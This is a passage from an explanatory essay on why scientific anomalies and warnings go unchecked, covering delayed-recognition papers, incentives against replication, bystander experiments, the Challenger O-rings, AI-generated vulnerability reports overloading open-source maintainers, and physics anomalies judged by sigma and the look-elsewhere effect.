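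Papers by famous scientists can also have high scores. The 1935 paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete scored 2,258, and its citations took off only in 1994. But Niels Bohr published a reply within months, so physicists had not neglected the paper even though few cited it.

About 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about 30 years. It drew wide attention after researchers studying networks of all kinds used his data to test methods for finding groups.

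### How common are sleeping beauties?

Estimates of the number of sleeping beauties depend heavily on the definition. Ye and Bornmann (2016) review earlier counts and add their own in *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences*. In a 2003 study, Wolfgang Glänzel and two colleagues searched almost 450,000 papers from 1980. Van Raan (2015) later counted sleeping beauties in physics, in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, and van Raan and Winnink (2019) counted them in medicine, in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*.

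| Count | Sleep | Awakening | Papers found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues, strict | At most 2 citations in 5 years | At least 100 more by 2000 | 29 | 0.6 |
| Glänzel and colleagues, looser | Only 1 citation in 3 years | At least 100 more by 2000 | 77 | 1.7 |
| Ye and Bornmann, natural sciences | At most 2 a year | More than 20 in 4 years, with a peak at least 10 years after any early one | 126 | 7.6 |
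| Van Raan, physics | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 5 a year for 10 years | 389 | 3.8 |
| Van Raan, physics, higher threshold | At most 1 a year for 10 years | At least 10 a year for 10 years | 41 | 0.4 |
| Van Raan and Winnink, medicine | At most 1 a year for 5 years | At least 5 a year for 5 years | 5,247 | 12 |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the physics and medical counts give the share of little-cited papers that later awoke, while the others give the share of all papers examined. The two physics rows can be compared, since they differ only in the number of citations required after the sleep. Doubling that number removed nine-tenths of the cases.

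In his 2004 study, van Raan found that the number of sleeping beauties was inversely proportional to the length of the sleep raised to the power 2.7 and to the yearly citations afterwards raised to the power 6.6. Sleeping beauties were therefore about 6.5 times rarer when the sleep was twice as long, and nearly a hundred times rarer when the yearly citations afterwards were twice as high.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, because scores ran continuously from low to extreme. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Their method calculates a score without a cut-off, but *Delayed Recognition* points out that anyone who wants to count sleeping beauties still has to pick one.

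Van Raan and Winnink think easier access to journals stopped a rise in the share of medical papers that slept for five years, although they did not test this separately. That share roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, but by 2007 it had fallen back to about its level of twenty years earlier.

### Garfield's doubts, and the fate of his own paper

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, introduced the term "delayed recognition" in 1980 and collected examples for more than a decade. By 2004 he doubted that the phenomenon mattered much. He and Glänzel reported in "The myth of delayed recognition?" that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 had started with few citations and later become highly cited. They concluded that nearly all significant research was well cited within three to five years.

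Their figures are good evidence that papers that become highly cited usually do so early. They are much weaker evidence about significant research in general, because a valuable paper that nobody ever cited could not count as a late success.

Mir and Ausloos argue that Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition was itself recognized late. People other than Garfield cited it only ten times in its first 25 years, through 2004. Van Raan's 2004 article on sleeping beauties got 14 citations in its second year alone. Citations of Garfield's article later rose, peaking at 19 a year in both 2018 and 2023. Its beauty coefficient is about 160 or 145, depending on the peak used.

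The article was a sleeping beauty by van Raan's definition but not by Garfield's own, which allowed at most ten citations in the first decade and counted self-citations. Garfield had cited himself so often that the article had 21 citations by 1990.

Readers probably didn't ignore his work on the subject, either. He published the article in *Current Contents*, a magazine that he owned and edited and that the main citation databases cover badly. When he returned to the topic there in 1989, readers sent him examples of delayed recognition. He published their letters, which most citation counts leave out, and checked their cases against his index.

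### Papers that nobody ever found

The studies of sleeping beauties include only papers that somebody eventually cited. Ke and colleagues had a database of 35.2 million papers but analysed only the 22.4 million with at least one citation, which left out 36 per cent. *SciSciNet*, a later collection with beauty coefficients for 52.7 million papers, has the same restriction. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* covers only the 5 per cent of papers with the most impact. Adding the uncited papers would not help, because a paper with no citations has a beauty coefficient of zero, the same as a paper whose citations peaked immediately. Citation data therefore cannot show how many uncited papers contain something useful, though many may not.

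A lost result can also turn out to be important even if researchers never start citing the paper that reported it. When someone else makes the same discovery, later researchers can cite the new paper and never look for the old one. By the time anyone recognised Shmaonov's measurement, Penzias and Wilson had already won a Nobel Prize for theirs.

Citations measure attention from other authors rather than importance, and they can miss practical use. Van Raan found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were oriented towards applications. In medicine, he and Winnink found that a rapidly growing share had been cited in patents before they awoke, so inventors were using these papers while other scientists still rarely cited them.

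## Why nobody follows up: rewards, costs and waiting for others

Someone who reads about an odd result and understands it may still leave it for others to check. A proper check takes time that she could spend on her own research, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose it would take a year, in which she could otherwise earn one unit of credit from ordinary work. There is a 5 per cent chance that the anomaly is real, and showing this would earn her 10 units. If it is an error, she gets 0.2 units for a short paper that few people read. On average, the check earns her:

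0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.69

A researcher gains more from continuing her own work than from checking an anomaly. If a real anomaly is worth 100 units to the field, the check is worth about 5, but nobody has a good personal reason to do it.

### What a researcher gains or loses by checking

Scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever reports it first. Soon after Penzias and Wilson found the cosmic microwave background, Peter Roll and David Wilkinson of Princeton measured it at a second wavelength. Their result made it much more likely that the radiation came from the early universe, but they did not share the Nobel Prize. Competition for priority can also lead many scientists to follow up an anomaly when it looks like a major discovery. Physicists wrote about 500 papers on the 750 GeV excess, a hint of a new particle at CERN.

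Many checks find nothing unusual and end in a null result, an estimate too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) tested how economists judge such results. Of 14,087 researchers invited from 200 leading institutions, 480 took part. Each read four short descriptions of studies. One described a trial that gave $8,000 to half of a group of 1,188 school leavers, mostly from poor families, to help them through university. Some readers were told that the money had raised the graduation rate by 6.6 percentage points, and others were told that the increase was 1.1 points. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 2.9 points in both versions.

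On average, the economists put a study's chance of publication 14.1 percentage points lower, or about a quarter lower, if it had a null result. They also rated it lower for quality and importance, and journal editors penalized null results about as much as doctoral students did. The penalty grew by another 6.3 points when the description said that experts had predicted a large effect. A researcher who fails to find a widely accepted anomaly has this kind of unexpected null result, even though it should change more minds than one everybody expected.

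Readers may reasonably find a null result unhelpful if it is imprecise. An estimate of 1.1 points with a standard error of 2.9 is compatible with effects from about −4.6 to 6.8, so it does not rule out the larger effect of 6.6. But the estimate of 6.6 is just as imprecise. In a second experiment, doctoral students and early-career researchers mistakenly rated null results much less precise than positive results with the same standard error.

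Chopra and colleagues measured the penalty economists expect from journals, and only 3.4 per cent of those invited replied, so the actual penalty may be larger or smaller. But the expected penalty is what matters when someone is deciding whether to begin a check.

A check that leads somewhere new can take years to pay off. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied 661,643 papers from 2001 and scored their novelty from their reference lists. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together:

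novelty = sum over new pairs of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Pairs of journals are rated for similarity from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for pairs that papers tend to cite alongside the same other journals. A paper therefore gets a high novelty score if it combines work from fields that have little to do with each other. Nearly nine in ten papers scored zero. Wang and colleagues called the top 1 per cent in each field highly novel and compared them with the papers that scored zero, allowing for differences such as field and number of authors.

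| Outcome | Highly novel papers |
|---|---|
| Odds of being in the most-cited 1% after 15 years | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from their own field | No significant difference |
| Odds of being in the least-cited 10% after 15 years | 15% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal (its average early citations) | 17% lower |

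In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. Within their own field they were at a disadvantage for seven years, and people in that field are likely to decide whether the author gets a job or a grant.

To avoid trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if a later paper used it again within three years. This also excludes combinations that nobody took up, so novel research may succeed less often than the table suggests.

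A researcher who wrongly announces that an anomaly is real may lose standing. The Scientist's *Retractions Damage Scientists' Reputations* describes a study by Alessandro Bonatti and his co-authors of 376 scientists with retracted papers. Citations of their other work fell by about 10 per cent, and by nearly 20 per cent if they were prominent. These figures probably exaggerate the risk of an honest mistake, because many retractions involve fraud, and the researchers found that prominent scientists suffered more than others only in cases of misconduct.

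### Rebuttals that few people cite

Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington followed seven well-known fisheries papers published in *Nature* or *Science*, and the 24 rebuttals to them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations in total and the rebuttals had 323. On average, an original paper got 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal.

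The rebuttals also seem to have changed few minds. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that only 5 per cent of the citations of the original papers were critical, and that the originals were cited as often after the rebuttals as before. Authors who did not cite a rebuttal accepted the original without question. A few other authors cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it criticised.

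Seven papers from one field are a small sample, and a rebuttal can be wrong. One reader of the Scholarly Kitchen article also said that researchers in his field simply stop citing a discredited paper, and so have no reason to cite the rebuttal. Citation counts miss everyone persuaded in this way. Still, the seven papers kept their citations, and a study of economics found something similar. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Few people cited the comments, which made no difference to citations of the original papers, even when they found serious problems. When surveyed, original authors and replicators often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood.

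Experts may not bother to reply to a paper they think is flawed. The marine science blog Southern Fried Science discusses a paper it describes as badly flawed, which most qualified specialists left unanswered. The blog suggests that some were too busy, some feared a rebuttal would raise the paper's citation count, and some thought hardly anyone would read the paper. An outsider might take their silence to mean they had no objections.

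Complaining to a journal can also be slow. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a group of researchers who reported problems in 172 papers in 2019. Where editors acted, their notices appeared an average of five years after the papers were published.

### The volunteer's dilemma

When many people could check an anomaly and one check would be enough, each has a further reason to wait. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people decides, without consulting the others, whether to act. Anyone who acts loses c. Everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c, if at least one person acts, and nothing otherwise.

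Someone on her own should always act. In a group, she should act if nobody else will and wait if somebody else will, but she doesn't know which. Suppose that everyone waits with the same probability, q. If she acts, she gets b − c. If she waits, she gets b unless all the others wait too, which is worth b × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The situation is stable when the two choices are equally good, because then nobody gains by changing her behaviour. Setting them equal gives:

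q^(N−1) = c/b

chance that nobody acts = q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, c/b is 0.2:

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding people to a group makes each member so much less likely to act that the group as a whole becomes less reliable. It also wastes effort, because in a group of ten there is about a 50 per cent chance that two or more people do the same job.

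Real groups do better than the model predicts. When Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory, people in larger groups volunteered less often, but the chance that nobody volunteered went down. The model also assumes that acting is equally burdensome for everyone. Some scientists may already own the right apparatus or enjoy the problem, and a larger community is more likely to include one. The first to succeed may also get credit that the others do not, which makes waiting less attractive. The dilemma therefore fits dull checks with little reward better than possible discoveries.

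### The smoke-filled room

People may also wait because they take other people's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke in through a vent and waited up to six minutes for someone to report it.

| Who was in the room | Smoke reported |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
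| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |

If students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, each would have had a 25 per cent chance of not reporting the smoke, and at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

The volunteer's dilemma can't explain the students who sat with the actors. The actors clearly weren't going to act, so a student who thought there was a fire had every reason to go for help. Most of those who stayed told the experimenters afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. Some had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each student in a group could see that the others looked calm, but couldn't see whether they were just as unsure.

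A published anomaly that nobody has followed up can mislead readers, because each may assume someone competent has checked it and found nothing. This may be partly why chemists went a century without testing whether atmospheric nitrogen was a single gas.

### The argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, applied the experiment to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that a fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AGI, so people who waited until it was socially safe to worry would wait too long.

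Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in 2021 that people seldom escape danger by waiting for an alarm. She accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another demonstration, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. In her view, people usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few people risk looking silly by speaking early. An alarm can help a little by giving nervous people a reason to get up that does not depend on their own judgement.

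Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about whether embarrassment stops people from responding until some public event removes it, or only slows them down. The smoke experiment doesn't settle this. Three of the eight groups reported the smoke without an alarm, but six minutes was too short to show whether the other five would have reported it later. Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace thinks other people's calm is a good reason to wait.

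### The Challenger O-rings

People can also get used to an anomaly after seeing it many times with nothing going wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They investigated, and later tests and calculations suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, so they accepted erosion up to that limit. When later flights showed further damage, including soot that had blown past the first ring, they found reasons to accept that too. Vaughan argues that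 they were following their own rules, and that each decision seemed reasonable because it differed so little from the one before.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was less sympathetic. In one case a ring had eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

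The earlier flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of the shuttle's record of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. A perfectly safe shuttle would have produced the same record every time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.38, so the record should have reduced the odds of a 1 in 25 risk, relative to perfect safety, by less than two-thirds.

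In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues advised against flying below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had the worst gas leak past a sealing ring, but another leak had happened at 75 °F (24 °C), and NASA managers were not convinced that cold was the cause. The company's managers then withdrew the advice.

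The commission found that when managers looked for a link with temperature, they compared only the flights on which there had been damage. There were seven of these, at temperatures from 53 °F to 75 °F, with no obvious pattern. The link appears when the undamaged flights are included (the sea had claimed the boosters from one flight, which leaves 23):

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
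|---|---|---|
| 53–63 °F (12–17 °C) | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81 °F (19–27 °C) | 3 | 16 |

All four flights in the colder group had damage, compared with three of the 19 in the warmer group. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. The undamaged flights showed that damage was uncommon in warm weather, but they had seemed irrelevant because nothing had happened on them.

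The joints were expected to be at about 31 °F (−1 °C), far colder than on any previous flight, so the data could not show exactly how dangerous the launch was. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at that temperature was at least 13 per cent. Their estimate was an extrapolation, but a risk that high was a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

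### When there are too many reports to check

Even people who want to check every report may not have time. Since April 2026 the AI company Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos models to look for security flaws in important software. Much of that software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse the code, and small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of some of the flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck broke down its 7,349 entries as of 2 November:

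| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The count of 217 understates the repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have fixed, only 217 of which have the status "fixed" in the ledger. But even with 629 repairs, most of the reported flaws were still open. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ends its review with an advertisement.

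Many other findings had not reached a maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers ask for a scan and check the results themselves, which moves much of the work to them.

One project that signed up was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) that a single email on 5 November listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 rated low in severity and one medium. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that, of the first 34, the curl team decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

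Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all the key maintainers already felt overloaded, and that over the past few years more than 90 per cent of reports had quickly turned out to be less than high severity. Some people told him to ignore anything found with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* that these reports are typically accurate and that some describe real vulnerabilities, so ignoring them would leave users exposed.

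When there are more reports than anyone can check, an important one may get no answer because nobody has reached it. Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, five of them serious, and can check 40. If the maintainers pick at random, 60 per cent of the serious reports go unanswered, and so do 60 per cent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an unanswered report is no more or less likely to be serious than an answered one.

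Checking the reports with the highest severity ratings first helps maintainers only if the ratings are informative. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Anthropic's model Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. If 92 of the 100 reports are rated high, including all five serious ones, limiting checks to those 92 raises a serious report's chance of being checked only from 40 to 43 per cent.

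Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public and to send only the more serious ones privately. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, although he expects each report to take as much effort as before. He accepts that attackers can also read the public reports and will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

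## What anomalies and warnings usually turn out to be

The best defence of ignoring anomalies is that most of them are mistakes. Brown (2014), in *How myths and tabloids feed on anomalies in science*, writes that the vast majority of peculiar findings come from bad data, faulty methods or a misunderstanding of what existing theories imply. He gives examples but does not count how many findings turn out this way.

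Hooper (2023), in *What Makes A Discovery?*, gives five possible causes of an anomaly in physics. It may be a chance fluctuation, or the measurement may contain a mistake. The physicists may have underestimated the systematic uncertainties, which come from faults that more data will not average out, or they may not have accounted for how many places they searched. The fifth possibility is new physics. A physicist who ignores an anomaly is betting that the cause is one of the other four.

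### Sigma and the look-elsewhere effect

Physicists state the strength of an anomaly in standard deviations, or sigma. One sigma is the typical size of the random scatter in a measurement, so a 3 sigma result lies three times that far from the expected value. Chance alone produces a result at least 1 sigma too high about one time in 6, at least 3 sigma about one in 740, and at least 5 sigma about one in 3.5 million (Dorigo 2016, *Extraordinary Claims*). Particle physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons 2023) compares the odds of reaching 5 sigma by chance to those of correctly guessing 22 coin tosses in a row.

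These figures are the probability of the data if there is no new effect, not the probability that there is no new effect, which also depends on how likely a new effect was before the measurement. Lyons illustrates the difference by pointing out that even if 60 per cent of murderers eat toast for breakfast, very few people who eat toast are murderers.

A coincidence is also less surprising if people had many chances to find one. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Lyons describes an archaeologist who noticed that a line through two stones at Stonehenge pointed to an ancient monument in France. If the builders had placed the stones at random, that particular alignment would be very unlikely. But the chance that some pair of stones points to some ancient monument somewhere in the world is above 50 per cent.

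In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated how many apparent new particles chance alone would produce. Physicists looked for new particles as peaks in charts of how many events they had recorded at each mass. He estimated that they plotted at least 15,000 charts a year, and a typical chart had 40 columns, any of which could be high by chance. The number of chance peaks he expected roughly matched the number of exotic particles physicists had announced, so he advised theorists to wait for peaks of nearly 5 sigma.

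His colleague Gerry Lynch had a program for friends who brought him a 4-sigma peak. It printed 100 charts containing only random variation, with the friend's real chart hidden among them. Lynch and the friend then asked physicists to pick the most surprising chart, and they often picked one of the random ones.

Dorigo spread 1,000 random events over 40 columns, made a batch of 100 such charts and kept the one with the highest peak. In one such batch, two neighbouring columns held 80 events where he expected 50. The chance of that in any given pair of columns is about 1 in 18,000. But each chart has 39 neighbouring pairs, so a batch has 3,900 places for a peak to appear, and one this high should turn up in roughly one batch in five.

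### The 750 GeV excess

In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, recorded more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass of about 750 GeV, or about 800 times the mass of a proton. Hooper uses the case to show how much the look-elsewhere effect can matter.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the peak | 3.9 sigma | 3.4 sigma |
| Chance of such a peak at this mass | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
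| Chance of such a peak at any mass searched | 0.018 | 0.055 |

To combine the two results, he takes the chance that ATLAS would see a peak at any mass and multiplies it by the chance that CMS would see one at that particular mass:

0.018 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.000005

A peak in the collider's data had about a five in a million chance of appearing by coincidence in any one search, close to the usual standard for a discovery. But physicists had carried out many thousands of searches. Across 10,000 searches, the chance of at least one such coincidence rises to about 5 per cent. The peak faded in 2016 as more data came in.

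The figure of 10,000 is a rough guess, and nobody can say exactly what should count as "elsewhere". Lyons points out that a graduate student might count only her own analysis, while CERN's director-general might count every analysis of the laboratory's data.

The choice greatly affects what a physicist should have believed. Suppose she put the chance of an unexpected particle of this kind at 1 in 100, and assumed that such a particle would certainly produce the excess. If the chance of a coincidence is five in a million, the likelihood ratio is 200,000 and she should be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the particle. If it is 5 per cent, the ratio is 20, the odds are 20 to 99, and the probability is about 17 per cent. Hooper recalls that even the excess's keenest supporters gave it no more than a 50 per cent chance of being real.

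In 2012 the same two experiments had announced the Higgs boson at 5.0 and 4.9 sigma, and most particle physicists called it a discovery almost at once. The evidence was stronger, but physicists had also expected to find the Higgs, so their prior was much higher. Some physicists would formally require stronger evidence for less expected results. Dorigo, adapting a table by Lyons, suggests 3 sigma for a process that theory firmly predicts and 7 for an exotic five-quark particle.

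### Strong signals with ordinary causes

A large enough sigma rules out chance, however many places people have searched, but it does not rule out a fault.

The DAMA experiment, under the Gran Sasso massif in Italy, used sodium iodide crystals that flash when a particle strikes them. If the galaxy is full of dark matter particles, the Earth meets more of them in June, when its motion around the sun adds to the sun's motion through the galaxy, and fewer in December. The DAMA team reported a yearly cycle of this kind in 1997. Its statistical significance had reached 8.9 sigma by 2010, and Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026) put it at 13.7 sigma in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*.

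Few physicists believe that DAMA detected dark matter. Xenon detectors more than ten million times as sensitive have found none. That comparison depends on how dark matter interacts with different elements, so two other teams, one in Spain and one in South Korea, built detectors from sodium iodide as well. Carlin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112*, combined six years of data from each. The table gives the size of the yearly swing in flashes per day, for each kilogram of crystal and each unit of energy:

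| | Size of the yearly swing |
|---|---|
| DAMA | 0.0105 ± 0.0011 |
| The two later experiments combined | 0.0005 ± 0.0019 |

The later result conflicts with DAMA's at 4.7 sigma, or 3.5 sigma over a narrower range of energies. DAMA's crystals might turn a particle's impact into light more efficiently than the other teams' crystals do. If so, the teams were not comparing the same energies. The Spanish team measured its own crystals, adjusted for the difference in efficiency for sodium, and still found no yearly cycle.

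Hooper concludes by elimination that the DAMA signal probably comes from an unknown systematic effect or a measurement error. Physicists have checked the anomaly thoroughly and mostly disbelieve it, but nobody has identified its cause in more than 25 years.

Physicists found the fault behind the apparent faster-than-light neutrinos within months. In September 2011 the OPERA team, also at Gran Sasso, announced with a significance of 6 sigma that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would. The team had spent months looking for a mistake before the announcement, and a further run produced the same result.

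The cause was a badly connected optical fibre in the timing system. The fault was subtle because, as Barlow (2025) explains in *A History of Disasters*, a loose electrical cable generally works or fails, but a loose optical fibre still passes some light. With less light, the voltage in the receiver rises more slowly, so the signal registers late. Running the experiment again with the same fibre reproduced the error, but ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, contradicted the result.

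OPERA's 6 sigma figure accounted only for errors the team knew about. Physicists can also misjudge the size of a known source of error. Dorigo calculates that if they estimate the dominant uncertainty at half its true size, a 5 sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and chance is about 20,000 times more likely to produce it than they thought.

Confirmation by other laboratories helps only if laboratories that find nothing also publish. In 1967 physicists at CERN reported, at more than 6 sigma, that the peak of a particle called the A2 was split in two. Others confirmed the split in 1969, but by 1971 it had disappeared. Barlow blames creative selection of data and a bandwagon effect, in which groups that did not see the split did not publish.

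An anomaly can also be a real effect with a dull explanation. From the 1970s, NASA's Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft slowed down slightly more than expected as they left the solar system. Physicists wrote hundreds of papers about it, many proposing changes to gravity or relativity. According to Brown, the cause was the spacecraft's own heat, which they gave off as infrared light. Light carries momentum, so the recoil from emitting it pushed on them very gently. As with the moon's acceleration, the accepted theory was right, but researchers had left something out when they applied it.

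### The muon and the Hubble constant in 2026

In 2023, Hooper named two other discrepancies at or near 5 sigma that physicists did not count as discoveries. One has since largely disappeared, and the other has grown.

The first concerns the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. Every kind of particle slightly affects the strength of this magnet, so a mismatch with theory could reveal an unknown particle. Measurements at Brookhaven differed from the prediction by about 3.5 sigma. Physicists at Fermilab repeated the experiment with much greater precision. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a final value that is accurate to 127 parts per billion and confirms the Brookhaven result.

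The measurement held up, but theorists revised the prediction. The prediction's least certain part is the effect of particles made of quarks. Theorists used to infer this effect from experiments that collide electrons with positrons, but in 2025 they switched to calculating it directly from the theory of the strong nuclear force. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), the main contribution rose from 6,931 to 7,132, in units of 10⁻¹¹. The 3 per cent increase brought the prediction into line with the measurement.

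That leaves the collision experiments, which disagree with one another. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) reports a BaBar result that fits the new calculations but conflicts with two earlier experiments, KLOE at 4.2 sigma and BESIII at 3.0. The disagreement still needs explaining, but it now looks more like a problem with some of the experiments than a sign of a new particle.

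The second discrepancy is over the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe expands. Astronomers get 73.5 kilometres a second per megaparsec when they measure the distances of nearby galaxies, but about 67 when they start from the cosmic microwave background and assume the standard model of cosmology. The gap had passed 5 sigma by the end of 2021, according to *Cracks in the Standard Cosmological Model* (2026), and *The Hubble tension* (2026) puts it at 7.1 sigma.

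The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it could come from an error in the distances. *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension* (2026) notes that astronomers have not agreed on those measurements. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026) combines several independent methods, in some cases without the usual chain of distances, and finds a gap of at least 2.7 sigma in every case. A single faulty method is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

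Some anomalies are too new to classify. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *LZ Sees Surprising Result in Search for Dark Matter* (2026) reported in September that a xenon detector had recorded an interaction that could be a sign of dark matter, but that physicists needed more data.

### Has anyone counted?

No one seems to have systematically counted how many anomalies in physics turn out to be real. The closest substitute is Dorigo's table of 14 claims from particle physics, of which six proved true and eight false. The false claims had strengths of 4 to 6 sigma and the true ones 3 to 5, so in this group a higher sigma did not make a claim more likely to be true.

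Whether theory had predicted the result was a much better guide to which claims were true. The true claims concerned the top quark, the Higgs boson and a predicted oscillation between particles. Physicists were looking for all of these, so by the usual definition they were not anomalies. Most of the false claims were surprises, and none of the surprises on the list turned out to be real. But Dorigo chose his examples to show the weaknesses of the 5 sigma rule, so they are not a reliable measure of how often surprising results are false.

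*Neutrino Mistakes* (Goodman, 2019) lists 30 topics in neutrino physics that might count as mistakes. A list of mistakes cannot show how common successes are, but the paper also mentions an anomaly that was real. Underground detectors recorded unexpected proportions of two types of neutrino that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The first calculations had left out an effect of the muon's spin, and some physicists still cited this error as a reason not to take the anomaly seriously after it had been corrected. In 1992 the IMB experiment appeared to rule out the idea that neutrinos change type, for a range of values that included the correct ones. The discovery that neutrinos do change type won a Nobel Prize in 2015.

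Goodman thinks his field does an excellent job of taking the right results seriously and doubting the wrong ones. But his evidence can include only results that have since been confirmed or refuted. If scientists ignored a real anomaly and never returned to it, he would not know to count it as a failure.

### Alleged false alarms about harm

Warnings may have a different record from anomalies. People who warn of harm often have some reason to suspect a particular cause, whereas a physicist may scan thousands of charts for anything odd.

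In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, volume 2, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precautionary regulation had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were false alarms: the artificial sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and the swine flu of 1976. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against the swine flu, but the expected epidemic did not occur.

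Hansen and Tickner rejected some of the other cases because the risk was real, and others because the evidence was still unsettled. They also rejected cases in which the authorities had never regulated the supposed risk, the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the critics were really objecting to a trade-off between two risks.

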